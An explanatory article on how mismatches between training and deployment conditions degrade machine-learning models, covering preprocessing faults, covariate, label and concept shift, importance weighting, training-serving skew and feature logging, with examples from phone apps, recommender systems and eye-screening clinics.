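# Mismatch between training and deployment conditions in machine learning: how it arises, how it is detected and what can be done

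## What a mismatch between training and deployment conditions is

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Developers train it on one set of data and then deploy it, which means using it on other data. A mismatch between training and deployment conditions is any difference between the two stages that changes the model's input or how software computes its output. Many mismatches lower the model's accuracy without producing an error message.

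*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case from a phone app that sorts photographs into categories. The camera stores each colour value as a whole number, usually from 0 to 255, but the app's neural network was trained on values between -1 and 1, so the app has to convert them. Suppose the developer converts them to values from 0 to 1 instead, a range that some other popular networks use. White still becomes 1, but black becomes 0 instead of -1, and 0 stood for mid-grey during training. Every photo therefore looks washed out to the network, with no dark tones. The network still names many objects correctly, but its accuracy fell by up to 20% in the paper's tests. The app doesn't crash, because the input array still has the right size and the right type of number.

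The app's developer may have had little chance to get the conversion right. According to Qiu and colleagues, it usually happens deep inside the training software, where even the model's author may be unaware of it. App developers then write new code to imitate it and have no easy way to check whether that code matches. Such problems also tend to surface late. In *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021), 36.2% of the faults showed no symptom until the app began making predictions, and some developers got unexpected results without any error.

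### The path of an input

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a label, the correct answer. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the input is a house's three bedrooms, two bathrooms and age of 15 years, and the label is its price, $345,000. During training, software computes a loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. Many developers fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples for their own task. Adaptation is a broader term for any training that fits a model to a task before use. Each use of the finished model on a new input is an inference, which for a language model means generating a response to a prompt.

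Google puts a condition into its very definition of machine learning: the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. In other words, inputs and answers turn up with the same probabilities as before. To see how that condition can fail, it helps to write out what happens to an input:

raw input r → prepared input x = g(r) → prediction f(x)

Here g is the preprocessing code, which turns a photo or a database record into the model's numerical input, and f is the model as it runs on a particular device and its software.

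The raw inputs can differ between training and deployment even when the code is correct and identical in both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, and a car designed for US roads that is imported to the UK.

A difference in g means that the same raw input reaches the model in a different form. The pixel conversion is a fault of this type. Hodge and colleagues mention another, in which a software module works in Celsius and the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Such a system would register a mild 20 °C as 20 °F, which is well below freezing.

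f can also differ when r and x are the same. Qiu and colleagues converted image classifiers to run on phones, kept the full 32-bit precision of their numbers, prepared the pictures correctly, and still measured accuracy 1 to 2% lower in some cases. They attributed the drop to arithmetic operations that were not exactly the same as in the original. Computers round as they calculate, so even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

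In a replay test, a developer runs one saved photo through both the training software and the deployed app and compares the numbers at each stage. This exposes differences in preparation and computation. The test can't detect that users photograph different things from those in the training set, because that difference doesn't make the software and the app produce different numbers for the same photo.

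### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe differences in the data through the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability that input x occurs together with correct answer y. It factors in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that follow students' learning, sets out:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Distribution shift is a difference in p(x, y) between adaptation and deployment. This joint distribution is the product of p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

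Under covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable), p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The usual example is the vision model trained on daytime images. Dark images become more frequent in deployment, but the correct label for an image of a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

Label shift means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of infectious disease, where prevention makes infections rarer but does not change the clinical signs of an infected patient. Suppose 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people cough. If 20% of the population is infected, a coughing patient has the infection with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. If prevention cuts the infected share to 5%, the probability falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. A model that learned the 67% figure will now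 flag too many patients as infected.

In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. If a clinic lowers the blood pressure at which it diagnoses hypertension from 140 to 130, a patient with a reading of 135 is now diagnosed as hypertensive, even though their blood pressure is the same. Supervised training estimates p(y|x), which is why *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept shift (which it calls "concept drift") as perhaps the hardest type to adapt to.

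Real cases often fit none of these definitions. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) puts such cases in a further class, "other shift". *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common tasks, so this class may be large. But the same paper states that nobody can meaningfully predict the labels of the new data without making some assumption.

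It is not always possible to tell from the data which assumption is right. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) deals with estimating how common each class is in new data, a setting in which covariate shift and label shift cannot be told apart from the data alone. For example, if the new data have no labels, they provide information only about p(x), which both types of shift can change. The choice between the assumptions has to be based on knowledge of how the data arise. Diseases cause symptoms, for instance, so label shift is a natural first guess for a diagnostic model.

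These types do not correspond exactly to the stages in an input's path. Nightfall changes the raw inputs and can be a pure covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues also list the Celsius fault as a cause of covariate shift, but it does not fit their definition if x is the number that the model receives. In the Fahrenheit training data, 20 was associated with icy roads, but in deployment it means a mild afternoon, so p(y|x) has changed along with p(x). A difference in computation is not a distribution shift, because the inputs and correct answers stay the same and only f changes. A method that examines only the inputs will miss it.

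### Mismatch from the first day, and drift

The pixel fault is present from the moment the app is released, but other differences develop later. *Introduction to Model Monitoring*, Google Cloud's documentation for a service that monitors models in use, gives the example of a model that predicts how much a customer will spend. Such a model may be accurate at launch and become less accurate as shopping habits change. The documentation defines training-serving skew as a deviation of live data from the training data, and drift as a significant change in live data over time, measured against earlier live data. The newer version of the service uses "drift" for both comparisons.

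The baseline determines which faults a monitor can catch. If an app has sent washed-out photos to its model since release, comparing this week's photos with last month's shows nothing unusual. Comparing them with the training data would show the fault, provided that the monitor records the numbers after preparation and not the original photos. This requires access to the training data, which a developer who has downloaded a finished model often lacks. Google Cloud offers drift detection for such cases.

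### Why a good test score does not reveal the problem

Before releasing a model, developers usually check it by dividing the original dataset into three parts, a procedure that Google's *Datasets* teaches to beginners. The model learns from the training set, developers use the validation set to compare versions, and they keep the test set for a final check on examples that played no part in training. Held-out data can reveal when a model has merely fitted the peculiarities of its training examples.

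Validation and test sets do not guard against a mismatch, because they come from the same dataset as the training data and normally pass through the same preparation code. In the phone example, every test photo went through the original conversion and reached the network with values from -1 to 1, so the score was accurate for photos prepared that way. A test set ten times as large would only have made the score more precise. Google warns beginners that any transformation of the training data has to be repeated on the validation set, the test set and the real-world data. The developer's usual test does not cover the real-world data. When a model has a low test loss but performs poorly in practice, Google advises finding out how the dataset differs from real life.

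Hodge and colleagues call the belief that training, test and live data all share one distribution the "closed-world assumption". Google's glossary calls a related assumption, that data are drawn independently from a distribution that never changes, "the ideal gas of machine learning", because it is useful in mathematics but almost never holds exactly in the real world. For automated driving, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a safety result covers the roads, weather and traffic in which it was measured, and that wider conclusions need additional evidence.

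### Recovering the deployment error with importance weights

Under covariate shift a test score can still be useful, because there is an exact way to convert it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, write a model's error in each setting as an expectation, that is, an average of the loss in which each pair of input and answer counts in proportion to its probability. If p(y|x) is the same in both settings, the deployment error is

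E_deploy[loss] = Σ p_deploy(x) p(y|x) loss(x, y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_adapt(x) gives

E_deploy[loss] = Σ p_adapt(x) · [p_deploy(x) / p_adapt(x)] · p(y|x) loss(x, y)

which is an average over the adaptation data with an extra factor. Hence

E_deploy[loss] = E_adapt[w(x) loss], where w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_adapt(x)

The factor w(x) is the importance weight, and it measures how much likelier an input is in deployment than in adaptation.

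Suppose a vision model errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, and night images are much more common in deployment than they were in adaptation.

| | Share in adaptation | Share in deployment | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 40% | 2% | 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.444 |
| Night | 10% | 60% | 20% | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 |

The average error on the held-out test is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In deployment it is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%, more than three times as high, although the model is no worse at either kind of image. The deployment figure can be estimated from the held-out data by using the weights. Among 1,000 held-out images, 900 are day images with 18 errors and 100 are night images with 20 errors. Counting each day error 0.444 times and each night error 6 times gives 8 + 120 = 128 errors per 1,000, or 12.8%. Most of that estimate comes from only 100 night images, and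 two more errors among them would have raised it to 14%, which is one reason weights need to be used with care.

The identity requires that p(y|x) be unchanged, a condition that can easily fail when x is a summary such as "day" or "night". If the night images in adaptation show lit city streets and those in deployment show country roads, the 20% error rate does not apply in deployment. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* makes the more general point that p(y|x) may be the same in both settings for the full inputs but differ for simplified versions of them.

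Every deployment input must also be possible in adaptation. If the adaptation data contained no night images, calculating the weight for night would require dividing by zero. A program that skipped night images would give day images a weight of 0.4 and report an error of 0.8%, leaving out the 60% of deployment where the model is weakest. Chen and Xia show a more fundamental problem, which is that p_adapt(y|x) has no definite value for an input with zero probability in adaptation, so whether p(y|x) has changed there has no answer. They get around this by pairing deployment inputs with mostly nearby adaptation inputs and comparing the labels of each pair, which relies on a statistical distance between the two datasets. The phone app needs no such method. Few ordinary training photos lack dark tones altogether, so there is hardly anything to reweight, and the remedy is to correct the conversion.

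## Two programs that prepare the same input differently

In the phone example, the training software and the app each had their own code for converting pixels. Many systems that run on servers have the same structure. A bank's credit model may use the number of transfers a customer made in the last 24 hours as a feature, a property of the input used for prediction. One program calculates this number for many past customers to build the training set, and another calculates it for a single customer who is waiting for a decision. Both programs should compute the same preprocessing function g, but nothing guarantees that they do, and a difference between them is the classic cause of training-serving skew.

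### Why the preparation code exists twice

Building a training set is a batch job. A program can attach comment counts to a million documents with one large database operation, and it doesn't matter much if that takes an hour. A live system has to handle each request as it arrives, with a separate lookup for each, as Zinkevich explains in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide drawn from Google's experience. Code that is fast at one of these jobs is often slow at the other, so developers write a separate program for each.

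The need for speed can also lead a team to use two programming languages. For its search tool Dash, Dropbox calculates features with Spark, software for processing large datasets. It replaced the Python code that delivers those features to the model with its own service in Go, because it needed to handle many requests quickly. Dropbox still calculates the features in one place, but a team that also rewrites the calculation in the faster language has to keep two versions identical. Zinkevich warns that using two languages makes it nearly impossible to share code.

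Often different people write the two versions as well. Almeida reports that at the bank Nubank, data scientists usually train a model and engineers put it into use. In one of Almeida's examples, an engineer took "transfers in the last day" to mean transfers since midnight instead of in the last 24 hours, so at one in the morning the live feature covered only one hour. In another, the training data came from an R package that recorded the size of an empty list as missing, while the live Java code recorded it as 0. Each version makes sense on its own, and neither causes an error message.

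### Feature skew and time travel

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), by Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google, sorts mismatches between training and live data into feature skew, distribution skew and scoring/serving skew. Feature skew means that a feature has different values for the same example in training and in live use. The simplest cause is that a developer adds a feature to the training code but forgets to add it to the live code.

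The system that recommends apps on the Google Play home page had a fault of this type. The team found a few features that were always present in the training data but always missing from the logs of live requests, so the model had learned to use information that it never received in practice. Removing the discrepancy raised the rate of app installations from that page by 2% in an experiment with real users.

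Pinterest more recently found the same fault in models that predict conversions, such as purchases. According to sysdesign-wiki, a site that summarises engineering posts, the training logs contained entire groups of features that nobody had connected to the system that serves live predictions. These included counts of visits to other websites over the past 1, 7, 30 and 90 days. Pinterest Engineering's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes the resulting discrepancy between offline and online results as a "frustrating blocker" for new models.

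Feature skew can occur even if both programs run the same code. One form, which Breck and colleagues call time travel, affects features that come from a database whose contents keep changing. Suppose a model predicts whether a person will click on an advertisement, and one feature is the number of clicks the advertisement has received so far. Two advertisements appear on a page at noon on Monday. The training program builds its examples on Tuesday night and reads the click counts from the database then.

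| Advertisement | Clicks on Monday at noon | Did this person click? | Clicks on Tuesday night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Yes | 50 |
| B | 10 | No | 12 |

On Monday the live model received a count of 10 for both. The training set pairs 50 with a click and 12 with no click, so the new model learns that a high count is strong evidence of a click. Part of that evidence is circular, because the 50 clicks include the click the model is supposed to predict.

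If each advertisement appears only once, its count on Tuesday night equals the label, 1 if the person clicked and 0 if they didn't. A model that copies the count will score 100% on held-out data, since the test examples contain the same leaked answer. But every live count is 0 at the moment of prediction, so this model will never predict a click. In the notation of the previous section, the prepared input is x = g(r, D), where D is the state of the database, and D can differ between training and deployment even when both use the same code for g.

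A difference between training and live use can also be intentional. People click more often on whatever is at the top of a page, so Zinkevich suggests including each item's position as a feature during training, which lets the model attribute some of the clicks to position rather than to the item. In live use, the position isn't known until the model has scored the items, so every item gets the same default value. Zinkevich advises keeping position separate from the other features, ideally by adding its effect to the rest of the score. The default value then shifts all scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

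### Skew from sampling and from selection

Breck and colleagues use the term "distribution skew" for a batch of training examples that contains a different mix from the live data, even though each example may have correct features. In their example, a system trains each day's model on a sample of the previous day's data because the full volume is too large. Any flaw in the sampling then changes the mix. Zinkevich warns against taking files 1 to 12 and ignoring files 13 to 99. If the files are in time order, that sample contains only the early hours of the day.

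Sampling unevenly is safe if the developer keeps track of each example's probability of selection. Suppose a day's data contain 100 clicks and 9,900 cases without a click, and a developer keeps all the clicks but only 1% of the rest. Clicks then make up about half of the sample instead of 1%, and a model trained on it without correction would greatly overestimate the click rate. Zinkevich recommends weighting each example by one divided by its probability of selection. Each of the 99 remaining cases without a click then gets a weight of 100, which restores the total of 9,900 and the true click rate.

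Almeida mentions another way the same problem can arise. A bank trains a model on customers' first loans, and engineers then also apply it to later loans. Every feature is correct, but the training data contained no examples of customers who had already borrowed.

Scoring/serving skew arises when a system scores many items but presents only some of them. In Breck and colleagues' example, a model scores a hundred videos and shows the user ten. If the user clicks on one, it becomes a positive example for the next day's training and the other nine become negative examples. The remaining ninety have no labels and may never enter the training data, although the next model must score videos like them. If the model wrongly ranks a video low, the user doesn't see it and so can't correct the error by clicking on it.

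For spam filters and similar filters, Zinkevich proposes letting a random 1% of traffic through unfiltered and training on it. A filter that blocks 75% of spam will still block a little over 74%. Some users will receive spam that the filter would have blocked, and a better filter would have blocked more of it, so he considers the method less practical for filters that block 95% or more.

### A fault that enters the next training set

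Live data often become training data, so a fault in the live code can spread to the training data. Breck and colleagues describe an example based on an outage at Google. An engineer reorganised some live code and introduced a bug that set a whole-number feature to -1 for some requests. This can happen if a call to another system fails and the code stores the error value as if it were a measurement. The model kept making predictions, but they were less accurate for those requests.

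The system logged the live data, attached the correct answers when they arrived, and used the result to train the next model. The training code accepted -1 because it is a valid whole number. From then on the training data and the live data contained the same error, so comparing them would no longer have revealed it. A rule about which values the feature may take could have caught it.

### Replaying a photo through both pipelines

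To prepare a photo, a phone app usually extracts the red, green and blue values from the camera's data, shrinks the photo to the size the network expects, and converts the numbers. It also has to make sure the picture is upright. In 2021 Qiu and colleagues built ML-EXray to check these steps with a replay test.

The developer first adds a few lines of code to the app so that it records the output of each step. The app then reads saved test images from a memory card instead of the camera. A reference pipeline, adapted from the model's original training code, processes the same images on a workstation. If the app is less accurate than the reference, ML-EXray compares the two sets of records to find where they differ.

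For one pixel with the wrong scaling from the previous section, the records look like this:

| Step | Training software | App |
|---|---|---|
| Extract red, green, blue | 200, 120, 40 | 200, 120, 40 |
| Resize | 200, 120, 40 | 200, 120, 40 |
| Scale | 0.57, -0.06, -0.69 | 0.78, 0.47, 0.16 |

All later numbers will differ too, because each layer of the network takes the previous layer's output as its input. The developer therefore looks for the first step where the records differ, which here is the scaling.

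Two correct pipelines may still differ slightly because of rounding, so the comparison needs a measure of size. Qiu and colleagues take the root-mean-square error between the two outputs (square the differences, average them and take the square root) and divide it by the range of the output:

normalized error = rMSE / (max e − min e)

Here e is the list of output values from one layer. Dividing by the range makes errors comparable between layers with large and small values. For the pixel above, the rMSE is 0.59 and the training software's values span 1.25, so the normalized error is about 47%. A jump in the error at the input suggests a problem in the preparation code, while a jump at a later layer suggests a problem in how the phone carries out that layer's arithmetic, for example after quantization.

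Further checks, which the paper calls assertions, identify the type of fault. To test for swapped colours, the program compares the app's output with the reference. If they differ, it swaps red and blue in the app's output and compares again. If they now match, the app was supplying the colours in the wrong order. Developers can write similar checks for any error they suspect.

Qiu and colleagues inserted such errors one at a time into apps on Pixel phones and measured how often widely used image classifiers ranked the correct category first.

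| Error in the app | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A different resizing method | 1–3% change |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% loss |
| Pixels scaled to 0–1 instead of -1–1 | up to 20% loss |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% loss |

When shrinking an image, area averaging uses every pixel that falls within each new, larger one, while bilinear resampling uses only a few neighbours and can create false patterns in fine detail. The loss from swapped colours depended on how much each model relied on colour rather than shape. Rotation did the most damage, even though developers had included randomly rotated or flipped images in most of these models' training to make them robust.

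Models that locate objects in a picture were less sensitive. Swapped colours and wrong scaling lowered their standard precision score by up to 4%, and a different resizing method changed it by only 0.1%. Wrong scaling of the spectrogram, a picture-like representation of sound, made speech models perform much worse. These experiments measure the harm of each error but not how often developers make it. The errors tested came from conversations with engineers who ship such products.

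Resizing can have a much larger effect than 1–3%. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model that measures the heads of unborn babies on images from a handheld ultrasound probe. Resizing the images directly squeezed them along one axis, and the average error was 49.45 mm. Letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and fills the empty space with a border, reduced the error to 16.59 mm with the same images and the same trained models. The squeezed heads fit a smaller ellipse, so the model measured every head as too small. Somebody who used only the squeezed images would have blamed the handheld probe for an error about three times as large as the one that remained with letterboxing. A model that outputs a length depends directly on the image's proportions, whereas a classifier may still recognise a dog in a squeezed image.

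Even small preprocessing effects can distort other measurements. *Is INT8 Portable?*, another paper from 2026, found that storing image classifiers' numbers with fewer bits lowered their accuracy by 0.12 percentage points. Switching between two common ways of resizing and cropping images lowered it by 1.07 points, about nine times as much. A developer who changed both at once could easily blame the compression for the whole loss.

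App developers often have to write the reference pipeline for a replay test themselves. They may then make the same mistake in both the app and the reference, so the records match and the test misses it. Qiu and colleagues therefore supplied correct reference pipelines for popular models. Checking the preparation steps took four lines of code with ML-EXray and 25 without it, and recording slowed the app by at most 3 milliseconds per image. The detailed comparison of all layers can take more than 100 seconds on the phone, but it only needs to run when accuracy has dropped.

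Server systems allow a similar test with real requests. Almeida recommends logging the features of every live prediction with an identifier, running the training code for the same cases and dates, and joining the two sets of results. If the training code gives 5 for a feature and the live log has 10, one of the programs is wrong. Nubank tracks the share of exact matches per feature and day and the size of the differences, since a mismatch in the fifth decimal place is usually harmless. The join has to keep cases that appear on only one side, because a live request without a counterpart in the training data may mean the model is serving customers it wasn't trained for. A team can do this before launch by running the model in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions that nobody uses.

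### Training on the values that the live system used

The best protection, according to Zinkevich, is to save the features that the live model received and train on those. In the advertising example, the live system reads a click count of 10 on Monday, makes its prediction, and writes the 10 to a log. When the person clicks, another program adds the click to the logged example. The training set then pairs the click with the count of 10 rather than the later count of 50. YouTube's home page team switched to this method and got significantly better quality and simpler code. For teams that can't log everything, Zinkevich suggests logging a small fraction, which is enough to check whether training and live values agree.

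Logging also makes it possible to change features gradually. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a feature's values or coverage step by step in live use. The system sends the adjusted values to both the model and the log, so regular training on new data lets the model adapt to each step. Logging does not protect against the -1 bug, because the log records whatever the model received, correct or not. A new feature also can't be used for training until the live system has logged it for some time.

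For recommendation systems, the main obstacle to saving inputs is the amount of data. These models read a user's history of actions, and at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, the length of that history grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025. Suppose a user has 10,000 past actions and opens the app 50 times in a day. Saving the full input each time means writing 500,000 actions, nearly all of them copies. In *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) analysed one of Meta's products and found that with very long histories, storing and moving the data took more resources than training the model on its graphics processors.

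One solution is to store each history once and save only a short description of the model's input. Recent actions, which may still change, go into the log in full. For older actions, the log contains the start time, the end time and the length, plus an optional checksum to verify the result. The training software uses this description to rebuild the history from the archive. Any action after the original request lies outside the time limits, so it can't leak into the training example. The method cut the data written to the shared training set by 46.2%. However, the training software now has to look up the histories, and loading a batch of data took 9.7% longer for the model with the longest histories.

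Guo and colleagues argue that the reconstruction is exact because nobody changes or deletes old actions. But they also report that the daily update of the archive removes actions connected with deleted content or accounts. In those cases the rebuilt history can't match what the live model received, although the checksum can be used to detect the mismatch.

Actions that arrive late can also make the training input differ from the live input. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for ByteDance's storage system. Suppose a user performs actions numbered 0 to 8, and a network delay holds up actions 4 and 5. The live model requests everything from time 2 onwards and receives actions 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. ByteDance logs only the most recent part, actions 6, 7 and 8, together with the time range from 2 to 8. By the time of training, actions 4 and 5 have reached the archive, so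 a reconstruction based on the time range returns all the actions from 2 to 8, including the two that the live model never received.

USDB avoids this by giving each action a second number for its order of arrival. The log records the highest arrival number at the time of the prediction. Actions 4 and 5 have higher arrival numbers, so the reconstruction leaves them out. Summaries also have to match what the system had recorded at that time. If it first recorded that someone watched 2 minutes of a video and corrected this to 5 after the prediction, the training example has to contain the 2.

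Zhu and colleagues compared complete rebuilt histories with the live input over two hours of operation. With arrival numbers, 97–100% of the histories matched exactly, and the system had to log only about 10–20% of each sample. Without them, 16–25% matched. A single extra action anywhere in a history counted as a failure, so most of the data may have been correct even then. The comparison did not measure how much the recommendations improved.

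### Shared code and feature stores

If the live system logs the features it produces, the training program doesn't have to calculate them again. A team that still needs to calculate features for past data can use the same code in training and in the live system. Batch and live processing will access databases differently, so Zinkevich recommends splitting the work into two steps. Each program first gathers its information into a human-readable object with the same structure. A shared function then converts that object into the model's numerical input. Developers can inspect the object for errors and only have to write the conversion once.

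The same principle works for language models, where the prepared input is text. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a system that ranks job candidates with a language model. Training and live use share one configuration, which determines how the system writes out the information about the job and the candidate. The configuration has a version number so that later improvements to the shared code don't change the input of a model that has already learned from the old format. The drawback of sharing is that the common code has to run in both environments and be fast enough for live requests. Zinkevich's test for success is that the same example should get exactly the same score in training and in live use.

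A feature store calculates features centrally and supplies them to both training and deployment. It usually has an offline part for building training sets and an online part that answers live requests quickly. To prevent time travel, the offline part uses a point-in-time join, which gives a training example from time t the latest value from time t or earlier. In the advertising example, this returns 10 clicks for both advertisements, provided that the store has kept the old counts. Almeida recommends feature stores because a central team takes over the work. However, that team also has another system to maintain, and the store has to keep a long record of past values.

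### Stale features

Even a correct point-in-time join can supply a value that the live model didn't have. The pipeline may not finish processing Monday's count until Wednesday, for example. DoorDash found this problem in its delivery app in 2024. It had built its training data as if features were one day old, but most values logged in live predictions were two to three days old. Some were older than four days and had probably just remained in the feature store. When the company built training data with a longer simulated delay, the gap between offline and live results narrowed.

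DoorDash's remedy left the features as old as before but removed the mismatch, because a model that trains on three-day-old counts can learn how much to rely on them. Old data still contain less information than fresh data, even if training and live use agree. Zinkevich reports that Google Play once used a table that nobody had updated for six months. Refreshing it raised the installation rate by 2%, the same amount as repairing the missing features, which was a different fault.

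How old a feature can get follows from the design of the pipeline. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, considers features that a system recalculates at regular intervals and gives the bound

age ≤ L + W + d

where L is the time an event needs to reach the pipeline, W is the interval between calculations and d is the delay in reading the result. Immediately after a calculation the age is at its minimum, L + d. One feature in the tests had L = 15 seconds and W = 10 seconds, with a very small d, so its age moved between about 15 and 25 seconds. If a decision requires data from the last 10 seconds, this feature will always be too old, and no amount of shared code will change that.

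Rajula tested what happens when a system replaces any feature older than an age limit with its last acceptable value. In a simulation with five features, 92% of decisions were wrong when the limit was at most half of each feature's maximum age, but only 0.4% were wrong when it was slightly above half. On a real pipeline, the error rate also dropped at nearly the same point, but from 35%. About 5% of the real readings were older than the formula allows, typically by a fraction of a second, after the computer had briefly stalled. The decisions came from a fixed rule and artificial data, so the experiment supports the formula for age but does not show how much worse a trained model would perform.

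The first simulation also missed part of the problem because it always read the features immediately after an update, when they were newest. With the limit at 70% of the maximum age, one feature was never too old in that simulation but was too old in 60% of readings on the real pipeline. Simulating reads at random moments reproduced the 60%. A replay test that runs right after each update would also miss features that become too old between updates.

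### Meta's Memory Layer

Stored results can become stale even when training and live use share the same neural network. Instagram's video feed, Reels, has to score about a thousand videos for each request within a few dozen milliseconds, which is too little time to process every video from scratch. Part of the network therefore calculates each video's embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the video) in advance, and the live system looks it up in a cache. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the mismatch this caused. In training, the model always received a fresh embedding. In live use, the embeddings came from a version of the network that could be hours old and from a separate data table that lagged by several hours, and some new videos had no embedding at all.

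Their solution makes the cache part of the model during training. The network calculates a video's embedding e and writes it to the cache, and the part of the model that scores the video reads the cached value, just as it will in live use. The writing step reuses the normal training procedure, which changes a stored value m by subtracting a learning rate times a gradient. With a learning rate of 1 and a gradient of m − e, the update is

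m − 1 · (m − e) = e

so the old value is replaced exactly by the new one. The training system also processes videos that nobody has watched yet, only to fill the cache, and sends updates to the live system every 15 seconds. If a video is still missing, the model relies on general information such as its author.

Meta measured the effect with Normalized Entropy (NE), which is a model's loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate. Lower values are better. The gap is (NE_live − NE_train) / NE_train. The gap fell from 12.11% to 1.64% for predicting which videos later stages of the ranking will select. If the training value were 0.800 both times, for example, the live value would have improved from 0.897 to 0.813. The gap fell less for predicting whether users will share a video, from 5.24% to 3.42%.

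A gap can also shrink because the training result gets worse, so these figures alone don't prove that the live predictions improved. Experiments with users provide better evidence, with the rate of sharing and the time spent watching both rising by 5–6% for new videos. The new system also had a 50% larger cache and delivered updates faster, so not all of this improvement came from the better match between training and live use. The system used 30% less computing resources to train and publish models. Na and colleagues tested it on a single product with internal data, so nobody outside Meta can repeat the measurements.

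They attribute the remaining gap to three differences. The live system stores embeddings with fewer bits than the training system, its cache still lags slightly behind the latest version of the network, and training never includes a truly empty cache entry. They plan to address the last difference by simulating missing entries during training.

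## Different devices, places and users

A model can fail in live use even when the training and deployment pipelines process every saved photo identically, because the live inputs come from different cameras, places or people. Developers rarely choose this mismatch. A product that hasn't launched has no live inputs to learn from, so they use the nearest substitute. They may train a model for a village clinic on diagnosed images from a hospital, which already has thousands of them. In a laboratory, engineers can stage faults that rarely occur in a working machine. Paid annotators can write example questions on demand, but unlike real users, they don't need the answers. Language models can simulate users at almost no cost, so nobody has to talk to a half-trained assistant.

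Noise in speech recognition is a simple example. A microphone records the voice along with every other sound in the room. Studio recordings are nearly silent between words, but in a kitchen the hiss of an extractor fan fills those gaps and overlaps with soft consonants such as "f" and "s". The correct transcript is the same in both cases, but a model trained only on studio recordings has had no examples of noisy speech to learn from.

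### Five phones and the same picture

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) measured how much the camera alone affects image classification. They fixed five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The phones took 68,125 photos, from five angles, of pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks shown on the screen. One neural network, MobileNetV2, then classified all the photos.

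The network's accuracy was between 59% and 64% for every phone, but for 14–17% of the pictures, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this instability. For example, a network could be right on 60 of 100 pictures with each of two phones, but on only 52 with both. Each phone would then have 8 successes that the other lacks, so 16 pictures would be unstable although the accuracies are identical.

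Some of this variation is random. An untouched phone took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, and the network labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". But instability was much lower within one phone model than between models, so the team tested possible causes separately.

| What differed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression quality | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
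| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Software that turns sensor data into a picture | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system | not reported | 0.6% |

These percentages can't be added up, because one picture may be unstable for several reasons. For the largest, 14.1%, the researchers processed the same raw photos with Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, because no phone gave them full access to the special processor that corrects colours and removes noise before any app receives a photo. The result shows that such processing can change many predictions, but not how much any two phones differ. The 0.6% came from two phones that decoded JPEG files differently, and it disappeared when the team used PNG files.

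An app developer can control little of this. Recording raw images and converting them all with the same software reduced instability by only 11.5% on average, and only two of the five phones could record raw images. Fine-tuning on photos from different phones helped more. The experiment kept the lighting and the objects fixed to isolate the camera, so it did not measure the effect of other things that change when people take photos at home.

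### Eye clinics in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Google developed a model that detects it in photos of the eye with more than 90% accuracy, then tested the model in Thailand, which has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes eight months of visits to 11 clinics there.

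*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a system that was trained on high-quality images and rejected any photo below a certain quality. Nurses photographed the eyes of dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose photos were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse believed their eyes were healthy. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photos.

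Here the mismatch left patients with no result rather than a wrong one, which an accuracy figure can easily hide. Suppose a system rejects 200 of 1,000 patients' photos and grades about 95% of the rest correctly. Only about 760 patients, or 76%, receive a correct result. Google changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photos together with the patients' records, and not everyone with a blurred photo had to travel.

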